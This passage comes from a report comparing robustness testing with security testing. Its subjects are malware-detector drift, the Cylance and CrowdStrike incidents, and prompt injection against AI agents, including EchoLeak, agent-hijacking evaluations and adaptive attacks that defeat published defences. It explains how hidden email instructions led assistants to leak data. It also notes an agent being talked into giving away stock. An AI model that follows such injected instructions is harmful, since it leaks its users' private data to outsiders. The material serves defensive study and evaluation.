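Those files came from *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built. They trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware. Many uses require a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products detected each of them. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the harmless test files, and did the same with malware from 75 families missing from the training data.

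| Malware in the test | Number of malicious files | Share of all test files | Precision–recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families only | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Initially undetected files | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The precision–recall score averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about the same as the share of malware in the test. The 0.997 therefore cannot be compared with the other two scores. But the undetected files made up a larger share of their test than the new families did of theirs, and the detector still did much worse on the undetected files.

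The AUC, used earlier to measure how well the sepsis model ranked patients, doesn't depend on the share of malware among the files. It fell from 0.997 for ordinary malware to 0.954 for the undetected files, so the chance that a random malicious file is rated safer than a random harmless one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Ageing can't fully explain the drop, because the undetected files came from all 64 weeks, including the training year.

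Joyce and colleagues call these files evasive because of what happened to them, since nobody knows what their developers intended. Some developers probably tested their malware against detection tools first. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools. Others may just have written unusual code without trying to evade detection.

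A detector that is kept up to date can still be vulnerable to attack. Li and colleagues attacked a detector designed to adapt to new malware each month. An attacker who had a complete copy of the model and could alter its input numbers directly got every malicious test file past it. That attack is somewhat artificial, because the altered numbers need not correspond to a working program. A more realistic attacker, who saw only the model's scores and had to keep the malware working, succeeded with 13% of files. Training the detector against the attacks cut both success rates to as little as 3.2%, but training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other.

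### One drop in detection with three possible causes

Suppose a company's detector caught 95% of malware in January but only 80% in June. As with sepsis, the correct labels arrive late, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) gives this delay as a reason why tracking error rates is of limited use for malware. Methods that use only the files, such as those in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), can raise an alarm sooner but don't reveal the cause. The true detection rate in June may also be below 80%, because malware that nobody ever recognises isn't counted as missed.

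Here are three invented explanations that all lead to 80%.

| Cause | What happened | January's malware, retested in June |
|---|---|---|
| New software habits | Harmless programs began to resemble malware, so the company raised the threshold to avoid false alarms | About 80% caught |
| New malware families | A third of June's malware is from new families, and the detector catches 50% of it | 95% caught |
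| Deliberate evasion | Authors altered a quarter of June's malware, all from known families, and the detector catches 35% of it | 95% caught |

The company should first run January's malware through the June detector. If the detector misses many of the old files too, its own settings or updates are the cause. If it still catches 95% of them, the malware has changed, and analysts should sort the missed files by family.

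If most of the missed files are from new families, the detector probably lacks examples of those families. Missed files from known families are more suspicious, and analysts should compare them with earlier versions. Changes suggest evasion if they lower the detector's score without affecting what the malware does. The evidence is stronger if competing products still catch the files, or if someone has been submitting slightly different versions of the same program. A false creation date adds little evidence, as Raff and Kapoor's figures show.

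When ordinary software changes, the company should retrain on recent harmless programs and then lower the threshold again. When new malware families appear, it needs experts to label samples before it retrains. Having experts label only the files the detector is unsure about works less well against evasion, because a successful attacker makes the detector confident that a malicious file is safe.

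Retraining alone is not enough to counter evasion because, as with KataGo, a detector that learns to recognise one trick may fail against the next. The company should also reduce its reliance on features that are easy to fake, add other kinds of detection and have testers try new alterations. It should search customers' computers for malware that has already got through, and warn those affected. These steps would be unnecessary if the change had come from honest developers starting to compress their programs.

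In practice the causes overlap, since a malware author can design a new family to avoid detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes drift in malware as at least partly "intertwined with the objective of evasion", while *TIF* (2025) attributes detectors' decline to "natural distribution changes caused by malware evolution". Researchers who use *TIF*'s description could classify a change as a natural robustness problem when a security team would call it an attack.

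### The Cylance bypass was a model weakness and a security flaw

On 18 July 2019, two researchers from the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make Cylance's antivirus product, which relied heavily on machine learning, accept known malware as harmless. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The work, including the write-up, took about a week.

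Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. CERT/CC considered the attack low-effort at either rate. If each of five malicious files has an independent 50% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 97% of the time.

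The researchers gave Cylance no advance notice because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied three days later, calling it a vulnerability but disputing that the bypass was universal. Its repair covered both ordinary software and the model. The company added anti-tampering protection to the program that extracts the features, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

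The Cylance vulnerability was a model weakness because the model gave too much weight to details that an attacker could change, which CERT/CC describe as a common problem in machine learning. It was also a security flaw because it let malware past an antivirus product. On 2 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

But the flaw didn't fit the usual system completely. CERT/CC's notice lists no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) later considered what would happen if flaws in models received such numbers, and expected communication between machine-learning researchers and security specialists to improve somewhat. Two of the paper's four authors had written the Cylance notice.

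CERT/CC doubted that the patch would stop all similar attacks and advised customers to keep other defences. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing firm SE Labs had tried the original technique and some others, and that the updated product detected every altered file. This is better evidence than a repeat of the original attack alone, but BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of files.

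### The CrowdStrike outage had no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the update was available for 78 minutes but crashed more than eight million devices. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments. Ten days later about 99% of the Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

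The update was meant to help detect new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to several errors, mainly a mismatch in the number of inputs, which CrowdStrike's checks missed. The crash did not involve an attacker or a file misclassified by a learned model.

The crash was still a cybersecurity problem because it was a failure of availability. A penetration tester looking for a way in would probably have missed the fault, and so would a robustness tester measuring detection rates on new malware. Installing the update on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have revealed it, but CrowdStrike relied on tests from March, before the update existed.

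Frequent updates are the usual remedy for ageing because they help a detector keep up with malware, but the outage also shows that every update can break something. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices and stopped at the first crashes, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of eight million. However, staged releases leave the remaining customers without the new protection for longer.

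### Whether intention is a useful dividing line

Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as assigning unintended disruptions to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. This division is hard to apply to malware detection because the evidence often doesn't show what a program's author intended. Intention is also a poor guide to harm. CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers while trying to protect them. The researchers who set out to defeat Cylance's product published a warning.

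Testers don't always need to know whether attackers meant to evade the detector. A time-ordered test measures how well a detector handles later malware, whatever mix of new ideas and evasion that malware contains. Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks on models as a "worst-case concept drift scenario", which treats both attacks and ordinary drift as changes in the data. But a time-ordered test covers only the attacks people made during the period tested, so the detector's maker still has to search for others.

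The best reason to distinguish deliberate attacks from other causes of change is that they require a different response. An attacker can share a successful trick and adapt when the vendor repairs the product, so the vendor needs to act quickly and keep the details private until customers are protected. In the Cylance case, the researchers believed they hadn't found a software vulnerability, so the details were public for three days before the vendor announced its fix.

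Whether a change was deliberate also matters for reporting. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) argues that established practices for disclosing and managing vulnerabilities can help with attacks on AI. A prompt report of an attack can protect other companies from the same attacker. A report that one detector has become outdated is less urgent for those companies, although the detector's own customers should hear about it. However, if only deliberate attacks had to be reported, vendors would have a reason to describe doubtful cases as drift.

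Intention matters when a court decides an attacker's liability. It matters less for the vendor's liability, which depends more on what the vendor could have foreseen and prevented. A vendor that never retrained its detector could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that criminals wrote the new malware. CrowdStrike had no attacker to blame, and an attacker's involvement would not have excused the missing test.

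Establishing intention is therefore useful after an incident but, as with the X-ray program, intention is a poor basis for dividing up tests beforehand. It is better to plan tests by asking whether anyone would gain from making the system fail and could try again after a repair. The answer is always yes for a malware detector, so its maker needs both time-ordered tests and deliberate attacks. If performance later drops and the cause remains unclear, the maker should search for malware the detector missed before treating the drop as ordinary ageing.

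## AI agents and prompt injection: model errors reported as security flaws

CERT/CC's notice on the Cylance bypass lists no CVE number, although the bypass let malware past an antivirus product. Six years later, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw that also began with a model misjudging its input. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a large language model assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email.

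### How an agent mistakes an email for an instruction

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A mail program can display an email that contains the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. A language model, however, receives commands and data together as plain language. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the emails. The model has to infer from wording and context which instructions to follow, and sometimes it follows the wrong ones. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

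Indirect prompt injection, which occurs through material that the model reads during a task, is a robustness problem. When a user asks for a summary of some emails, the correct response is a summary, whatever the emails contain, so a tester can count how often the model does something else.

The error becomes a security problem when the model controls an agent. A chatbot misled by a web page writes a bad answer, but an agent can search files, send messages and run programs with its user's permissions, so an outsider who misleads it gains some of that user's access without a password. The attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic points out in the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

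### What EchoLeak exposed

The security firm Aim Security built a working demonstration of the EchoLeak attack on Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker needed no account at the victim's company, and the employee who received the attacker's email didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions hidden in the email and leaked sensitive details to the attacker's server. Anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf was potentially exposed.

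Three safeguards failed. One was a machine-learning classifier that looked for injected instructions. The other two were conventional software: a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of websites the answers could load content from. A robustness test of the models would have covered only the classifier's failure. A penetration tester might have found gaps in the filter and the list, but would have had little reason to look for them without knowing that an email could control what Copilot wrote.

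Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against them.

Reddy and Gujral are only partly right to call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a product in real use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox. The user still had to click a link for the data to leave the company, a step that EchoLeak did not require.

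A victim may also have trouble noticing such a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The data left from the agent's servers, so monitoring software on the victim's computer and company network might record nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no evidence of real victims.

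### One flaw with two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical score of 9.3, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, repeats that score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave EchoLeak 7.5.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces the NVD's ratings. The attacker can work over a network (0.85), the attack has low complexity (0.77), and it requires no account (0.85) and no action by the user (0.85). CVSS multiplies these values by a constant to get an exploitability score:

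$$8.22\times 0.85\times 0.77\times 0.85\times 0.85\approx 3.9.$$

Adding 3.6 for a serious loss of confidentiality gives 7.5. The score rises to 9.3 if the scorer also assumes that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that the attacker can alter some data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later Copilot flaw with the same score, for which Microsoft made both assumptions. The same assumptions probably explain Microsoft's higher score for EchoLeak.

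Neither score includes the attack success rate. The closest rating is attack complexity, which has only two levels. Low complexity means an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. High complexity would lower the factor from 0.77 to 0.44 and the NVD's score to 5.9. A scorer has to fit every success rate into these two levels, whether a malicious email works nine times in ten or once in a hundred.

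A vulnerability record is still useful when a model fails only some of the time. It gives the flaw a common name, identifies the product and describes the possible harm. The EchoLeak record in the GCVE database (2025) includes an assessment, made three days after publication, that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. But the record lists no affected version, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. A customer therefore can't use it to check whether a later model or filter has brought the problem back.

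The record also classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in text before another component uses it. That category suits databases, where a stray quotation mark can turn data into a command and a programmer can make the mark harmless. It fits language models less well, because an email has no fixed set of dangerous characters to remove.

Microsoft published another data-disclosure flaw in Copilot in August 2025, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) scores at 8.2, and one more in October, which STAR Labs lists. Their one-line descriptions don't indicate whether they share a cause with EchoLeak. Counting such records doesn't show whether Copilot is becoming more or less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

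### New attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%

In January 2025, the NIST centre now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works with simulated email, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

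CAISI tested agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office environment's user tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly what the victim uses the agent for.

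The two tests used the same agent but different attacks. A buyer who relied on the 11% figure would have learned only how well the agent resisted attacks that its developer could already have known about.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. The average success rate across five of the attackers' tasks was 57%. These tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. File theft succeeded less often than the average, but it would do far more damage than the harmless email.

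### What 1.8 million attempts found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a much larger test in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Their goals included getting an agent to disclose medical records it should protect or make purchases it should refuse. AI systems judged the attacks first, and competitors could appeal to human experts.

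The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The study's headline rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it counts successes per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. Direct attacks, in which the competitor talked to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1%. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

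Gray Swan then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts most models approached 100%. These rates are much higher than a beginner could expect because the attacks were already proven. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later, harder contest, in which an attack had to make the agent do harm and also leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. The 464 competitors made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on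 the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a robust model.

Competitions also become outdated, because developers can train on the results. Gray Swan repeats this competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

### Twelve defences that passed fixed tests

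Developers have added many defences to their models, and most did well in their inventors' tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of them. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. For most of the 12, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search.

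Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. An automated attacker generates candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, changes the best ones and tries again. Searches used against image classifiers work in the same way, but alter pixels instead of words. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences add reminders to the model's input, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to ignore injected instructions. The fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adapted attacks 96%. The researchers compare this with image classifiers that had been trained only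 on weak or precomputed attacks and then failed against new ones.

Filters that scan text for injected instructions did little better. Adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many real notes. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions both times. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

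Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed that attackers had ample computing power and, in some tests, feedback from the defence itself. An attacker with fewer resources might give up, and the researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the hundreds of volunteers who competed for prize money often had only limited information, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a shared set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. These defences aren't strong enough to protect a company's files on their own.

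### Current rates depend on the test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (since followed by Fable 5.2) reports results from a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test is Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from its contests. The adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models.

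| Model | Fixed attacks: success in 1 try | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust of the three on the fixed test, but Opus 5 is clearly better against Shade. Claude Sonnet 5 did better still, with Shade breaking only seven of its scenarios. The choice of test changes the ranking, as it did for the image classifiers in noise and fog. Shade had practised on these exact scenarios, which a real attacker couldn't do, so its success rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. But it had practised against older models, and an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

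The 0.1% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. In about half of the coding runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the figure describes the product that customers use, not Fable 5.1 alone.

Most models from other companies did much worse on the fixed test, with attacks succeeding within 15 tries 24% to 53% of the time. The best of these models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%. Attack success also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6%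 of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, this gives about 63%, so an agent that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once against someone who can try a hundred times.

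Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates, and the formula gives the values in the last column.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme, invented case, an agent always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% for a single attempt, and it is still 1% after a hundred attempts at each scenario, because repetition doesn't help. More generally, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average chance of a break after $n$ attempts is

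$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^n$$

for $N$ scenarios, and this is never higher than the formula gives for the average rate. CAISI found the same effect when it repeated its five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly succeed.

This helps the defender little, because an attacker can keep returning to the one weak scenario. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that someone notices and blocks the sender. A tester should therefore measure success after one, ten and a hundred attempts, as Gray Swan did, instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

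### Find and fix, or estimate a rate

The usual penetration testing cycle of find, fix and retest works well for a default password, which gives the same result on every attempt. But if an email hijacks an agent in 20% of runs, a tester who sends it once will probably miss the problem. If the tester does find it and the client's fix has no effect, a single retest will still come out clean 80% of the time. It takes 14 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 20%, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 1%. The result applies only to that email, which the attacker can rewrite.

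*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration-testing manager at the security firm NVISO, argues that the usual methods assume a given input has one correct output. A language model can summarise a meeting in many acceptable ways, so the tester has to define limits on its behaviour and check whether it stays within them. The article slightly overstates the break with the past, since attacks on some conventional flaws also succeed only when the timing is right. But testers normally try to make such an attack reliable before they report it, and they may not be able to do so with a language model.

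Statistical evaluation follows the robustness procedure in the ISO/IEC draft, with a set of attacks as the disturbances and a tolerance for their success rate. It can show whether a new model is better than the old one. Its weakness is the choice of attacks, because testers cannot randomly sample the emails that criminals will write in the future. The tolerance is also hard to set, because even a low success rate can matter. At a rate of 0.1%, a company whose agents read 10,000 malicious emails a year should expect ten successful attacks.

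Testing agents requires both procedures. Red teams have to search for attacks that the fixed set lacks. Each attack they find should be added to the set and run enough times to measure its success rate.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Testing cannot prove that a model will always ignore a malicious email, so the safeguards that limit the damage have to be outside the model. An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send information out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. If an agent that summarises email cannot contact outside servers, it may still write a false summary, but it can't leak the inbox to a stranger.

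Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures organisations already use for agents. Isolation is a related measure. An agent that tests code from the internet can run it on a separate machine without passwords or customer files, so a malicious program has nothing valuable to steal. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents and restricting what the assistant may retrieve based on where the request came from.

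Permissions are also easier to test than the model. A mail server that refuses every message from the agent to an outside address will do so even if someone has misled the agent, and a penetration tester can check this in an afternoon. A filter that is itself a learned model gives weaker protection. Anthropic's products scan incoming text for injected instructions, which cut the share of Shade's attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and notes that an attack would have to defeat both. Multiplying their failure rates could still understate the risk, because Nasr and colleagues found texts that fooled a model and its filters together.

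Strict permissions make an agent less useful. An assistant can't answer customers if it can't read outside email, and users who must approve every action will soon stop reading the requests. Permissions can also contain mistakes, as the list of approved websites did in EchoLeak. It is more practical to require approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

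### Which model errors count as vulnerabilities

In April 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, by Musser, Lohn and colleagues, based on a workshop it had held with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The report argued that AI vulnerabilities don't fit neatly into the usual pattern in which someone finds a flaw and the vendor patches it, because retraining a model is expensive, may lower its performance and may not remove the weakness. Some workshop participants thought these weaknesses had more in common with algorithmic bias than with software bugs. The report still recommended extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI before building new ones.

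EchoLeak supports that recommendation. Although the flaw began with a misled model, it was reported privately, given a CVE number and fixed before publication. Bug bounty programs have adapted too. NVISO cites figures from the platform HackerOne, where valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025.

The objection is that Microsoft fixed one route and not the underlying weakness. NVISO argues that language models in general process trusted and untrusted text as one stream, so no patch to a single product can separate the two. If every text that misleads a model counted as a vulnerability, the list would be endless, and most entries would be out of date after the next model update.

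A workable rule is to count an error as a vulnerability when it lets someone do what the system's permissions should have prevented. EchoLeak clearly meets this test. A harder case is the office vending machine that Anthropic let its model Claude run at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Customers were allowed to talk to the agent, so bargaining with it wasn't hacking. By this rule, an agent that anyone can talk into giving away stock has a robustness problem, which becomes a security problem if a customer obtains, for example, another customer's payment details. In either case, the vendor should publish the measured failure rate, which a CVE record has no field for.

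Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, but only for high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents won't be in that class. They also find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for an agent's performance, though robustness comes closest. For example, an agent can complete every step of a task correctly while pursuing a goal it picked up from a stranger's email.

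### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and some reports described one of the company's AI tools as hijacked. If "hijacked" meant prompt injection, the theft would be by far the most expensive case on record.

Binance itself reported that the AI tool was involved. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account, which also includes a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets. The security executive Ori Segal, in The Jerusalem Post's article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, treats the company's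 own AI as the one new element in an otherwise familiar kind of attack.

The tool's involvement is therefore well supported, but "hijacked" could describe two events. The attackers may have planted text that misled the model, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have taken over an employee's account and used it to give the tool instructions, which it carried out as designed. In the second case, the model made no error, and testing its robustness would not have helped. The tool's logs could show whether the harmful instructions came from a logged-in user or from a document the tool had read.

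*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. These measures address stolen access and make sense whichever explanation is right. Limiting what the AI tool can reach would also make sense, because an internal assistant with a path to the wallet engineers' computers is dangerous no matter who gives it instructions.

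## German audit criteria for AI services: security and robustness examined together

Customers can't inspect the model or servers behind most AI services they rent over the internet, including Microsoft's Copilot, so they have to trust the provider or an independent auditor. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not to be confused with the British standards body) published criteria for such audits in its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), which covers both attacks on a model and its robustness. The catalogue sets a security baseline for services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve by training on more data.

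### Why AIC4 builds on a cloud security audit

AIC4 extends C5, the BSI's catalogue of minimum security requirements for all cloud services, which dates from 2016. C5 covers traditional IT security and management, and AIC4 adds only what is specific to AI.

The BSI's FAQ *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* shows how C5 and AIC4 fit together. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to have a systematic way to manage risks. AIC4 assumes that the provider has one, and its criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in it. A customer therefore usually needs both the C5 and AIC4 audit reports.

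The audit firm KPMG states that an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, an auditor's formal report on the provider's controls. But the BSI accepts that a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue instead of C5.

### What a provider has to analyse and disclose

The criteria fall into seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The BSI has no mandate on ethical questions, so AIC4 covers bias only where it affects information security.

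For security, the provider has to analyse the threat from AI-specific attacks, including those that extract data from a model, and put safeguards in place. It also has to control who can access training and input data. For robustness, it has to analyse systematically what would happen if the service were not robust, and take measures to improve robustness. The audit report should describe for customers the form of robustness the service has, the extent to which the provider ensures it, and its limits.

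These disclosures resemble Tamponi and colleagues' questions about robustness "of what" and "to what", but AIC4 leaves the customer to judge the answers. Suppose a report on an X-ray service states that recall falls by 2 percentage points on grainy images and that nobody has tested the service on deliberately altered ones. A hospital that sends images straight from its own scanners might accept this, but an insurer that lets claimants upload their own X-rays shouldn't, because a claimant could gain from altering one.

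The criteria cover development, testing, validation and operation, so the provider's work continues after release. The BSI advises customers to request both reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year.

AIC4 was written with the image classifiers and language-processing programs of its time in mind. It does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and the BSI acknowledges that the criteria would need adapting to cover it. This gap matters more now than in 2021 because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models and agents.

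### Design on one date, operation over a year

AIC4 audits can follow the pattern of C5 audits, which come in two types. According to *BSI C5* by the audit firm BDO, a Type 1 audit assesses the design of a provider's controls, and a Type 2 audit assesses their effectiveness over a period. A control is a rule or procedure that reduces a risk, such as a required test before each release.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a Type 1 report for its European Sovereign Cloud. The report covers whether the controls are suitable and in place. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) on the Polish provider CloudFerro is a Type 2 report and covers the period from 8 June 2023 to 7 June 2024. German law has required Type 2 attestations in healthcare since July 2025, according to the advisory firm Rödl (2025).

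Suppose a provider retrains its model every month and has a rule that engineers must repeat the robustness tests each time. A Type 1 auditor can confirm that the rule exists and makes sense. A Type 2 auditor can ask for the test records from the past year. If the engineers skipped three of the twelve tests and the auditor checks four months at random, the chance of missing every gap is

$$\frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}}=\frac{126}{495}\approx 25\%.$$

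The auditor therefore has about a 75% chance of finding at least one skipped test, and would certainly find one by checking all twelve months. The period also includes real updates, staff changes and perhaps an incident, which a check on a single date would miss. That makes a Type 2 report much better evidence about the life cycle.

But it is evidence more about the provider's procedures than about the model, because an engineer could fully comply with the rule by running the same weak attack test twelve times on schedule.

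### Few known audits and no second edition

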